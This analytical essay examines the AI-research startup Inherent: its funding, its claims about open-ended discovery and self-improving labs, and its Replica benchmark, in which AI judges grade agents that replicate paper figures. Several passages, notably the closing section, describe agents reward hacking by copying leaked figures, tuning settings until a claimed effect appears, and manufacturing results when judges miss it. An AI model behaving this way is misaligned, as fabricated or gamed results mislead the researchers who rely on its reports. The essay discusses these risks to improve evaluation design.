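| Company | Main work | Date | Round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences, US | AI and automated laboratories | March 2025 | Seed | $200m |
| Periodic Labs, US | AI and laboratories for physics and materials | September 2025 | Seed | $300m |
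| Edison Scientific, US | AI agents for research | December 2025 | Seed | $70m |
| AMI Labs, France | AI that models the physical world | March 2026 | Seed | over $1bn |
| Ineffable Intelligence, UK | AI that learns from its own experience | April 2026 | Seed | over $1bn |
| Inherent, UK | AI agents for research | May 2026 | Seed | $50m |
| Orbital Industries | AI for new materials | May 2026 | Series B | $50m |
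| Machenta, UK | Robotics | October 2026 | Seed | $40m |

AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, also in Europe, each raised at least twenty times as much as Inherent in the same year. Their founders, Yann LeCun and David Silver, are much more famous. LeCun helped to invent modern neural networks, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo. Inherent's round is "among" the largest only if the list is fairly long. Five months later, another new London company raised nearly as much, according to Tech.eu's *London robotics startup Machenta raises $40M seed investment* (2026). The claim isn't exactly false, but it makes Inherent's round sound more exceptional than it was.

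Still, $50m is a lot for a company with nothing to sell. Inherent's investors were mostly paying for the founders' records and an idea. Two of them, Radical and NVentures, also invested in Orbital, which received its $50m at a later stage, when investors could look at working technology. Rosenberg's newsletter reports that Orbital's main model simulates the behaviour of up to 100,000 atoms on one processor, and that the company already had a first product, a family of liquid coolants for computer servers.

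The American companies Lila and Periodic had more to build than Inherent because they combine AI with physical laboratories, which need robots, instruments and chemicals. All of Inherent's published experiments run on computers. Edison is a closer match, since it also sells the idea of an AI agent that does research, and it raised only $20m more than Inherent. Compared with Edison's round, Inherent's looks normal for its field.

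Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn to advance drug pipeline* reports that Jaderberg's company, which also grew out of DeepMind, raised a hundred times as much as Inherent. Isomorphic designs medicines, and drug development is extremely expensive, so the two don't need the same budget, but they compete for some of the same researchers in London. Inherent can't outspend its larger rivals, but Rosenberg hopes it can overtake "even the best-resourced labs" because its AI will speed up its own development.

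### What $50m buys

Inherent hasn't published a budget, so these are rough estimates of how much computing the $50m could buy. If the company rents H200s, the Nvidia chips it used for Faraday's tasks, for $3 an hour each, running one all year costs $26,280. The full $50m would then pay for about 1,900 chips for a year, with nothing left for other expenses. At $2 an hour it would pay for about 2,850, and at $4 about 1,430.

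Faraday's practice tasks would have used very little of this. Its training involved 52,720 attempts, each with at most an hour on one-seventh of an H200. That is at most about 7,500 full H200-hours, which would cost $22,600 at the assumed price. The AI judge also assessed every attempt three times, for up to ten minutes each, with the same computing resources as the agent. This adds at most $11,300, bringing the total to around $34,000.

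The larger costs were the processors needed to run and retrain the 27-billion-parameter model itself and the fees for OpenAI's models, which wrote code for the agent and judged the results. If the fees for one attempt and its three verdicts averaged $10, the final training run would have cost another $527,000. The human experts cost only £17,550 before bonuses, at £150 for each of 117 rankings. Failed training runs could easily have cost more than the successful one, but producing the published result probably took only a small part of the round.

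The staff's everyday use of AI may be a bigger expense. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, $50m would cover about 20,800 researcher-days, or 83 years of work for one person at 250 days a year. Inherent's August paper has eleven authors, whose use would cost $6.6m a year. OpenAI doesn't have to pay list prices for its own models, but Inherent has to buy them, so it may well be more careful about how much it uses.

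A hypothetical budget for a team of twenty puts these costs together:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at $300,000 each, including taxes and office costs | $6.0m |
| AI services | $2,400 per person per day, 250 days a year | $12.0m |
| Processors | 500 H200s at $3 an hour, all year | $13.1m |
| Total | | $31.1m |

On these assumptions the money would last about nineteen months, until the end of 2027. With 100 processors instead of 500, it would last almost two and a half years. The number of processors is the hardest part to guess, but Inherent seems to plan on having plenty. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff (Infrastructure Engineer, Compute Infrastructure)* describes a role at its King's Cross office running "GPU clusters", large groups of such chips, for its researchers and AI agents. The advertisement also describes the company as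 "well-funded", which is fair for the experiments it has published so far, but training a large model from scratch could use up the whole round.

Inherent will therefore probably need more money by 2027 or 2028, and it doesn't appear to have raised any since May. Tech.eu's funding database lists only the seed round. It also estimates a 28% chance that the company will raise another round, compared with a base rate of 44% for seed-stage companies. This estimate deserves little weight because the database includes only two of the fourteen named backers. The estimate is also lower partly because few of Inherent's backers have invested a second time, although the company has raised only one round.

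## What the lab said it would build, and the case for and against

In its May 2026 launch announcement, Inherent said much more about its goals than about how it would reach them. Tech.eu quotes its pledge to "write the playbook for AI-native science", meaning research organised around AI from the start. F4 Fund's startup directory entry, *Recursively self-improving to discover new knowledge*, carries text that appears to come from Inherent's home page. The text calls for "a new kind of research institution and a new kind of AI" and blames "legacy labs" for holding back breakthroughs and creating unnecessary ethical risks.

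Most of the other descriptions come from investors. Danny Rimer, a partner at Index Ventures, promised "a reimagining of the scientific method from first principles". Rosenberg's colleagues at Radical Ventures write in their profile of Inherent that the company applies self-improvement to its "research organization as a whole", as well as to its models. Rosenberg calls Faraday a "first-class citizen" of the company, on a level with its human staff, and says it finds papers, attends team meetings, runs experiments, manages the computers and helps with recruitment. Rosenberg describes all this in the present tense, but Index Ventures called Faraday a "system in development" at about the same time, and neither firm offers a demonstration.

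Collins gave a fuller account on Radical Ventures' podcast. According to the firm's summary, Faraday acts on ideas that come up in a meeting without waiting for a request. Inherent will use it first on its own technical work and then in other sciences, through partnerships. The company adjusts what its AI systems may do as trust in them grows. Collins expects some of their results to be hard to understand at first, like the odd-looking but efficient joints that design software produces. Collins hopes better interfaces will help people understand them.

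None of these accounts names the underlying model, a training method, a first scientific problem or a test of success. This is normal for a seed-stage company, but it means outsiders can examine only the reasoning. Inherent and its backers mainly claim that discovery depends on finding new questions, and that a lab rebuilt around AI could keep improving itself.

### The argument from unplanned invention

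Rimer told The Next Web that AI can't yet "figure out which questions are worth asking", and credited open-ended curiosity with penicillin, the microwave and the GPU (the graphics processor on which most AI now runs). *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), by Stanley and Lehman, gives the fullest version of this argument, and Inherent's researchers rely on it when they criticise systems built to raise a single score.

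Stanley and Lehman start from the idea that people reach ambitious goals through intermediate inventions, or stepping stones, which rarely look like the goal. Someone who judges each step by how close it seems to the goal will therefore throw the useful ones away. In a maze, for example, a robot that always moves toward the exit can get stuck behind a wall right next to it if the route out first leads away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards the robot for ending up somewhere it hasn't been before, and in mazes like this it finds the exit more often than a robot that always heads for it.

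The first step of the argument is largely right about components. The computer needed vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio. But Scientific American also says that the approach of the Second World War sped up the building of computers, because governments needed the calculating power. People with a definite goal put together parts that came from elsewhere. Penicillin has a similar history. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould by accident in 1928, but a team at Oxford deliberately turned it into a drug about a decade later.

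Index's opening story fits the argument badly. It describes how Michael Faraday produced an electric current in 1831 by moving a magnet through a coil. Faraday had been looking for this effect since at least 1822, when he wrote a note to himself to convert magnetism into electricity, and others had looked for it too. The story is a good example of someone choosing an important question, but not of an unplanned discovery. Index treats these as the same thing, but they need different evidence.

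### What happened when researchers aimed for the skull

The best evidence that goals can mislead a search comes from Picbreeder, a website where people could breed pictures between 2008 and about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each point's position and distance from the centre and returning its brightness. The site showed a user 15 pictures, the user picked the most appealing, and the software made 15 more by randomly altering the networks behind those picks. Users could publish a result for others to continue from.

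Stanley, who helped build the site, was breeding pictures from an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. A few choices later, the picture had become a car. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this gave Stanley the idea for novelty search. Another line of pictures went from a crescent to a doughnut, then a dish, and eventually a convincing skull, although the people who chose the early ones weren't trying to make a skull.

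In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to breed six pictures from the site again on purpose. They used the same kind of network and the same breeding software, but replaced the human user with a program that favoured the images that looked most like the target. They made 20 attempts at each picture, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

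| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Each failed attempt at the skull went through 4.5 million candidates, while the line of choices that led to the original involved only 1,110 (74 × 15). Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of likeness would make things worse, because it would penalise the doughnut and the dish even more heavily for not looking like a skull.

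The comparison overstates Picbreeder's efficiency, though, because the 1,110 candidates include only those on the line that led to the skull. Researchers still have on record 9,758 pictures that users published. At roughly 20 generations of 15 candidates each, that makes about 2.9 million candidates for the whole site, which is the same order of magnitude as one failed attempt. The site also produced thousands of other pictures along the way, but nobody showed that it could produce a skull on request. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that even a person would find it "virtually impossible" to breed the skull again from scratch.

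In response to the complaint that Picbreeder found the skull only once, they say the site's real achievement is that it kept producing interesting pictures, among them a dolphin, an octopus and a penguin. They consider this a fairer test than repeating any one picture. That is true for a source of surprises, but a hospital that needs a treatment for one particular disease would still prefer a method that can reach a specific goal.

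The historical examples have the same selection problem, since people remember penicillin and forget the detours that came to nothing. Suppose 1,000 scientists follow their curiosity and 10 of them make a great discovery, while 100 pursue fixed goals and 5 succeed. Two-thirds of the great discoveries would be unplanned, yet the scientists with goals would be five times as likely to make one. A list of famous accidents doesn't show which approach works better unless we also count the failures of both.

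In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) set the same skull as the target for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and reproduced it exactly. The 2011 failure was therefore limited to one kind of goal-driven search.

However, Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, found that the Picbreeder network had separate, reusable parts for different features of the picture, while the trained one was a tangle that they compare to messy computer code. The trained network's skull was much harder to vary in a meaningful way. If large models have the same flaw, they might answer known questions well but struggle to build on the answers. Kumar and colleagues present this as a hypothesis drawn from a "toy domain", and say they aren't arguing for Picbreeder's search over ordinary training.

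### Who decides what is interesting?

Picbreeder had no overall goal, but its users recognised a face or a car when they saw one. An AI that explores by itself needs something to do that job. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could do it. The researchers rebuilt the site and replaced its users with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2,000 sessions at a time. The model chose the parent images, published and titled the results, and rated the collection.

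With the basic set-up, the AI published dozens of trivial variations on the same few shapes, including foxes and fishbones. The human collection scored better on most measures. People also seemed to make bigger jumps between published pictures. One human line went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a comparable AI line passed through a car seat and a dashboard before reaching a car.

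Giving the model 1,000 different personalities closed most of the gap. On one measure of the variety of subjects, the AI collection scored 0.734 and the human one 0.730. But 10–20% of the pictures from runs with many personalities were noisy patterns that depicted nothing, and these may have inflated the score. These results support Rimer's view that AI is weak at open-ended exploration, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an old model by late 2026. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse, so the weakness doesn't simply disappear as models improve.

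It's also unclear how different open-ended search is from pursuing a goal. Novelty search also scores its results, by how unusual they are. And a search with a chosen destination can still explore widely. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) points out that in route-finding, novelty search comes close to a classic method for reaching such a destination.

Cambridge's Whittle Laboratory, which works on new forms of propulsion and power, takes roughly this approach. Its director, Rob Miller, compares possible designs to islands with hills whose height represents performance. Highfield (2026) explains in *How to Reinvent Invention* that ordinary optimisation climbs the hill the engineer is already on and may never find a taller one on another island. Miller wants to explore more islands and test ideas faster, while still caring about efficiency, weight and noise.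 Engineers can therefore accept most of Stanley and Lehman's warning without giving up their goals.

### Three old questions that AI answered in 2026

Index claimed on 31 May that "most AIs flounder when faced with discovery". A counterexample was already public, and Rosenberg's newsletter about the investment in Inherent included a news item on it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Finer grids do better, because with a spacing of one-fifth, two points that are three steps across and four steps up from each other are also one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.01, the number of pairs would eventually grow more slowly.

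An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026). The model built a regular lattice of points in a higher dimension and projected it onto the plane. The tools for this already existed, but people had mostly tried to prove Erdős right, according to Rosenberg's newsletter.

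In July, Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. For instance, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, of 1 everywhere, and its inverse is (*x* − *y*², *y*). Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" that the counterexample is very quick to check and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

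OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture, from 2002, is about colouring the points of a network where each link has a rule: once you colour one end, only one colour will do for the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell networks in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of other problems that most researchers believe have no fast solution. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

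Given these results, Index's claim is wrong about the strongest models, which have made discoveries by any ordinary use of the word. It may still be true of "most AIs". Other founders raised money on similar claims. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, describes the start-up Unreasonable Labs, whose co-founder Markus Buehler argued that language models cannot make new scientific discoveries on their own.

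The results also weaken the idea that a fixed goal hides the stepping stones. Woolley and Stanley's program could compare pictures but had no information about how one might lead to another. A model that can reason about a problem may try a higher-dimensional lattice because its reasoning shows how that could help, even though a lattice doesn't resemble a solution to a problem about points on a plane.

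Inherent's defenders can reply that people chose all three questions. Mathematicians had spent decades establishing that these problems mattered and what would count as an answer. Index Ventures did say that current AI excels in "well-defined problem spaces", and few problems are better defined than these. People can also check an unfamiliar mathematical argument line by line, while a new theory in biology might take years of experiments to test. The concerns about automated science in the essay *The Industrialization of Research* include the opacity of AI-generated theories and AI's unproven ability to make discoveries that change a whole field.

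The reply is fair, but it leaves Inherent with a smaller claim than Index made. AI may still be poor at choosing questions, but much of what people want from science, such as better batteries or a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, doesn't require new ones. Choosing questions also may not remain a human strength. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model from Induction Labs that trained on experience it had found for itself and then beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work. That is some evidence that a model can choose useful things to practise, although people still set the final test.

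A direct test for Inherent would be to have Faraday and human scientists each propose questions in the same field, give both sets the same budget, and ask experts who don't know the source to judge all the results, including the failures. Inherent hasn't published a test like this. In an August blog post, it suggested that Faraday could one day "replicate" imaginary papers and so "innovate without knowing it", but someone would still have to come up with imaginary papers worth replicating.

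### Can a lab improve itself?

Inherent's claim about its organisation could be right even if the argument from unplanned invention is wrong. Index calls Inherent a "recursive company", in which the research and the design of the organisation shape each other. Collins goes further and sees the organisation, more than the model, as the bottleneck in AI-driven science.

Both Collins and Rosenberg compare this to the history of factories. Early electric factories often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This is a good reason to think that labs will have to reorganise to get the most out of AI. But reorganising a car factory so that it makes more cars doesn't make it better at redesigning itself. A lab improves itself only if its output speeds up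 the next round of improvement.

Suppose Inherent takes ten weeks to produce a new version of Faraday, and that version helps the staff build the next one in eight. If later versions also take eight weeks, the lab has made a useful one-off gain. If each version cuts the time by another fifth, the next ones take 6.4 and then 5.1 weeks, and the improvement is compounding. Inherent couldn't tell the two apart from a single faster project, so it would have to track several rounds.

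It would also have to rule out other causes. A lab speeds up when it hires good people, rents more processors, or gets a better Codex for Faraday to direct, though that last improvement is OpenAI's work. A reasonable test would hold staff, computing and outside models fixed, randomly assign similar projects to the old and new versions of Faraday, and count the results that people outside the team could confirm. In August, Inherent wrote that Faraday's improvements "compound through the entire company" while people stay in the loop, but gave no measurement of this.

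Other researchers have measured self-improvement in single agents. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes the company's Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. It gained 30 percentage points on a programming test, more than doubling its starting score. There is no ready-made score like this for a lab's research. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that tries to improve agents and their evaluators together, though the team calls the work preliminary.

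Even large gains in one activity may do little for research as a whole. Suppose a project takes twenty weeks, ten of them spent writing code and ten on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes one week, and the project takes eleven. The whole goes 20/11, or about 1.8, times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still need ten weeks, so the most it could gain is a factor of two. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for the same problem in machines:

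overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. With *p* at 0.9 and *s* still at 10, the overall speed-up is 5.3. The work that stays slow limits the overall speed-up more as the rest gets faster.

In AI research, the remainder includes waiting for experiments to run. If agents write ten times as many experiments and the lab has the same processors, most will wait in a queue. Someone has to decide which to run and whether to believe the results. Agents could help here too, by picking more informative experiments or finding versions that need less computing, and Inherent hopes to train this kind of judgement. The calculation also assumes that the lab does the same projects as before. With coding so much faster, it might switch to projects that need more code and less waiting, and speed up by more than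 a factor of 1.8.

Inherent's decision to use Faraday on its own work first makes sense because its experiments run entirely on computers. Projects with a partner in chemistry or medicine would involve slower steps, such as growing cells or recruiting patients, that faster programming can't shorten by much.

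## Replica: turning published papers into graded tasks

Inherent made Replica, a set of 310 figure-copying tasks, from 100 published papers. It trained Faraday, the August model, on the 242 tasks that come from machine-learning papers. The other 68 come from papers that apply AI to fields such as chemistry, materials science and weather forecasting. Inherent held these out to test the finished model on subjects outside its training tasks. The held-out tasks require some knowledge of their subject, such as crystals, but the work is still training and testing models on a computer.

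The collection mixes classics from the 1990s with papers from 2026. It leans towards the team's interests, such as self-improving agents and learned learning rules. It includes Hughes's paper on rewarding agents for influence and Kirsch's on improving backpropagation. Falck and colleagues disclose that they or people they know wrote some of the papers, and say they scored these like any others.

### From a paper to a task

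Inherent's pipeline has four steps:

1. Find a figure that reports the results of an experiment. A diagram of a network's layout won't do, because there is nothing to run.
2. Mark a box around the figure on the page. If the box is too small, part of a curve stays visible, and if it is too big, the agent loses text it needs.
3. Black out the box, and give the agent the caption in a separate file.
4. Check the result by hand.

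Inherent corrected errors in the captions of 17% of the tasks, but only in time for the last 24 of Faraday's 659 training steps. The errors may have been small, but the caption is the agent's best clue to what the missing figure showed.

The agent has an hour on a slice of an H200, internet access, and paid access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It gets the models because some of the figures are about how language models behave. It must hand in a plot, the code and a write-up, and save each version of its work as it goes, so the judge can see whether a plot changed because the experiment improved or because the agent touched up the picture.

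If the original experiment fits within these limits, the agent must run it in full or lose marks. If it doesn't fit, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can and explain what it cut. A statistics experiment from 2000 may take minutes on modern hardware, but nobody could retrain AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model of how biological molecules fit together, in an hour on part of one chip. The agent must write the paper's central method itself but can use standard software for the rest.

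The rules forbid the agent to download the paper, invent results or rebuild the curve from numbers elsewhere in the text. It may use those numbers to check a plot that came from a real experiment, as human replicators do. The risk is that an agent that has read "six times faster" can keep adjusting its settings until it gets that result.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

A test is contaminated if its material was in a model's training data. Falck and colleagues accept that leading models have seen some of these papers and their figures. But they argue that Replica tests the process of replication, which no model can have learned because nobody recorded how the original figures were made. For example, a model that remembers the ReLU curves perfectly still has to train two networks within the hour.

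This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will recite a figure from memory, but memory can help in other ways. For a famous method such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, other people have posted plenty of code, tutorials and recommended settings online. A model trained on these can draw on the results of much of the trial and error, even if the inventors never published theirs. Its training data also shows what the curve should look like, so it can stop adjusting when its own curve matches.

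Falck and colleagues found that every agent they tested did worse on newer papers. They suggest two reasons: models have read less about recent work, and recent experiments need more computing, which makes them harder to scale down. Scores and publication dates alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents try to rediscover published findings, dealt with the problem by grouping its tasks by difficulty. Within each group, agents did not consistently do better on papers from before their training data ended. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also reports almost no difference. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right on older papers and 96.2% on newer ones, and Codex got 62.9% and 62.5%. But those agents started from the original studies' replication packages, so they had less use for memory than an agent working from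 a paper alone. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had to write new code, and again did about as well on newer papers. That comparison used only five papers on each side, so it could have revealed only a large effect.

A more direct method is to ask a model for the answer without letting it do the work. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a set of tasks from astrophysics papers, made models guess without running code, and they got fewer than 9% of the answers right. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked a model for a study's published result without giving it the data. Inherent could have each agent draw the missing figure from memory and score the drawing, but Falck and colleagues report no such test.

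The agent could also look the figure up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how agents can stumble on a test's answers while searching the web for legitimate help. A blog post about a famous paper may well reprint its best-known figure. Replica tells agents not to look up the paper's PDF or use existing code for it, and to keep to the spirit of the rules, but the rules don't mention copies of the figure on other web pages. When the makers of ReplicationBench left the key numbers visible in the papers, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying them, often after several honest attempts had failed. Falck and colleagues point out that blacking out the figure makes such copying easier to catch, because the agent has to fetch the original, and the judge can look for signs that it did.

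*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found public models that reproduce whole test questions with their answers. None of the models tested here can have seen Replica's tasks in training, because Inherent published them after the training data ended for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6, the public model from which it made Faraday. Contamination therefore probably raises the scores on the best-known papers but doesn't fully explain those scores.

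### How a rubric turns an attempt into a number

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task. It worked from the paper, without seeing the gold plot, the original figure that Inherent hides from the agent. The judge, which does see the gold plot, is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It has ten minutes for each attempt, and it gives separate scores for five things:

- visual match: whether the plot has the right panels, axes and curves
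- claim: whether the results support the paper's point
- implementation: whether the agent used the paper's method
- effort: whether it kept working on problems
- integrity: whether it avoided cheating

One task comes from *Additive logistic regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000), which explained in statistical terms why boosting works so well. Boosting trains a series of weak classifiers, each on a reweighted version of the data, and combines their votes. In the experiment behind the missing figure, each data point is a list of ten random numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, drawn from a bell curve. A point belongs to the "outer" class if the sum of their squares is above the median, about 9.34, and otherwise to the "inner" class. The weak classifiers are "stumps", each of which compares just one of the ten numbers with a threshold.

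Suppose two stumps use *x*₃. One adds 0.6 to the score for "outer" if *x*₃ is above 1.5, and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. The other does the same if *x*₃ is below −1.5. Together they contribute −0.4 when *x*₃ is near zero and +0.4 when it is far from zero in either direction, which is a crude U shape. Because each stump uses only one number, the total score splits into ten separate parts:

*F*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₀(*x*₁₀)

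The figure plots these ten functions. With enough stumps, each becomes a fairly smooth U, and all ten look alike because every number counts equally towards the sum of squares.

Claude's rubric gives full marks for visual match if the agent draws ten labelled panels, half marks if it draws only two or five, and none if it draws another kind of plot, such as an error curve. To meet the claim criterion, the agent must show ten clear and similar U shapes or honestly note any that came out lopsided. Implementation gets half marks if the agent boosts larger decision trees, which test several numbers together, because the model's score then no longer splits into ten parts.

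The rubric also prescribes half marks for an agent that finds each curve by varying one number while holding the other nine at zero. This is a mistake. With stumps, that method gives *f*₃(*x*₃) plus the other nine functions' values at zero, which are constant. If all ten functions were like the one above, the constant would be 9 × −0.4 = −3.6, so the agent would draw exactly the right U, only 3.6 lower. (It would be distorted only if the agent plotted probabilities instead of the raw score.)

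Here are three invented verdicts on an otherwise good attempt that used this method. The five scores are weighted equally. In the second verdict, the judge notices that the method is sound.

| | Verdict 1 | Verdict 2 | Verdict 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual match | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Claim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Implementation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Effort | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Integrity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
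| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

In the later stages of training, Inherent averaged three verdicts to get the reward, which here would be 0.82. If the judge had given 0.9 for implementation every time, the reward would have been 0.87. Averaging more verdicts wouldn't remove the difference, because the error is in the rubric.

Claude writes the rubric without seeing the gold plot, so that the rubric doesn't become a list of the original's details to copy, but this means Claude has to guess what the plot shows. For a 2002 paper on networks that learn precise timing, Claude inferred from the surrounding experiments that the missing figure compares two kinds of network, and it allotted half marks to a plot that shows only one. If the original shows only one, a perfect copy would lose marks unless the judge overruled the rubric.

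Other research gives mixed support for rubrics written by AI. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on paper reproduction and found that the best came close to a human baseline. But the AI rubrics were often too detailed and tended to produce high scores. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that different models write quite different rubrics for the same task, so Inherent's scores might have been different if another model had written its rubrics.

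In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers predicted an AI judge's scores better than chance from the rubric alone, without seeing the answer being scored. This matters mainly for comparisons between tasks. Falck and colleagues found that papers on language models are the hardest to replicate, but part of that difference could come from the rubrics. Comparisons between agents on the same task are less affected, since both agents are graded with the same rubric.

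The judge's ten minutes are enough to rerun a few hundred stumps but not to repeat an hour of training, so for larger experiments it must rely on the code and logs. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even advanced models score agents' long and complex work inconsistently. The judge, GPT-5.5, also wrote the code for both Faraday and its rival Codex in Inherent's tests, so if it scores code in its own style higher, both gain an edge over Claude.

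### Checking the judge against people

Inherent compared its rubric judge with human experts on ten machine-learning tasks. It chose tasks on which the rubric judge disagreed most with a simpler "baseline" judge, which was also GPT-5.5 but had one general set of instructions instead of a rubric for each task. For each task, Inherent took six attempts: four from different stages of Faraday's training, one by Claude and one by Codex. Nineteen experts produced 76 rankings of these attempts without knowing which agent had made each one. They could see the paper, the gold plot, the code and a record of everything the agent did.

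Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six attempts make 15 pairs. If a person and the judge put 9 pairs in the same order and 6 in the opposite order, τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

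| Who is compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself, on a second run | 0.66 | 83% |
| Baseline judge with itself, on a second run | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Baseline judge with people | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric judge is clearly more consistent than the baseline, but barely closer to the experts. Falck and colleagues also examined the pairs that the two judges ordered differently by more than a trivial margin. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of these pairs (*p* = 0.109). If people had no preference between the judges, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard, the study doesn't show that people prefer the rubric judge's verdicts.

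In their blog post, Falck and colleagues say the study validates that the judge "captures the research taste of experts". That claim is too strong. The usual standard for an AI judge is to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. *PaperCritic* (2026), a project on AI reviewers, met that standard, with agreement on the quality of review comments of 0.624 between the AI and people and 0.597 between people. Inherent's judge fell short, with agreement of 0.19 between the judge and experts and 0.30 between experts. Disagreement among the experts doesn't fully explain this, because a judge that had grasped their shared taste should agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Only the expert's judgements would be noisy in that comparison, while both sides are noisy when two experts are compared.

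Agreement with people is probably higher on ordinary tasks, because Inherent's study used the cases where two AI judges differed most. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of research reports written by AI, didn't select for disagreement and found correlations of about 0.70 to 0.75 between its automatic scores and experts' ratings. It also averaged the ratings of three experts, which removes some of the noise, so its figures aren't directly comparable. Inherent could check whether agreement is higher by repeating its study on randomly chosen tasks. It should include some from the science papers too, since all ten tasks in this study came from the training set.

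The better-supported finding concerns noise. Training compares attempts at the same task, so a judge is useful only if the differences between its scores mostly reflect differences between the attempts. Let *S* be the variance that comes from the attempts and *N* the variance that comes from the judge's inconsistency in a single verdict. Averaging *m* verdicts reduces the second to *N*/*m*:

share of variance due to noise = (*N*/*m*) / (*S* + *N*/*m*)

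With *S* = 0.010 and *N* = 0.006, for example, noise makes up 37.5% of the variance after one verdict and 17% after three.

Falck and colleagues measured this on 16 groups of eight attempts, and had each judge score every attempt eight times. Three verdicts from the rubric judge were about as precise as eight from the baseline, so the baseline's noise was about 2.7 times (8/3) as large relative to the differences it was measuring. A training step has 80 attempts, so the rubrics cut the judging from 640 verdicts to 240 for the same precision. The rubrics make the judge a steadier source of rewards, but the study of human rankings offers only weak evidence on whether it rewards the right things.

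### More papers, including wrong ones

Falck and colleagues estimate that the three big machine-learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, could supply 36,000 tasks a year. At Replica's rate of 3.1 tasks per paper, that would require about 11,600 papers. Spending five minutes checking each task by hand would take 3,000 hours, well over a year's work for one person. If 17% of the captions needed fixing, as they did in Replica, about 6,100 would need correcting.

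A harder problem is that some of those papers will be wrong. Inherent has mostly avoided this so far by choosing well-known, highly cited work. Falck and colleagues say a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that test such results thoroughly and report them honestly.

The present rubrics partly address this, since they give credit to an agent that admits its results differ from the paper's. But they mostly treat the difference as a shortcoming of a smaller experiment, not as evidence against the paper. Suppose a paper's claim is false. An honest agent reports that it found no effect and scores 0.70. Another tries different settings until the effect appears by luck, and scores 0.95 if the judge misses this and 0.20 if the judge catches it. Cheating then scores higher on average unless the judge catches it at least one time in three.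 Training on thousands of false claims with a judge that catches cheating less often than that would teach the agent to manufacture results.

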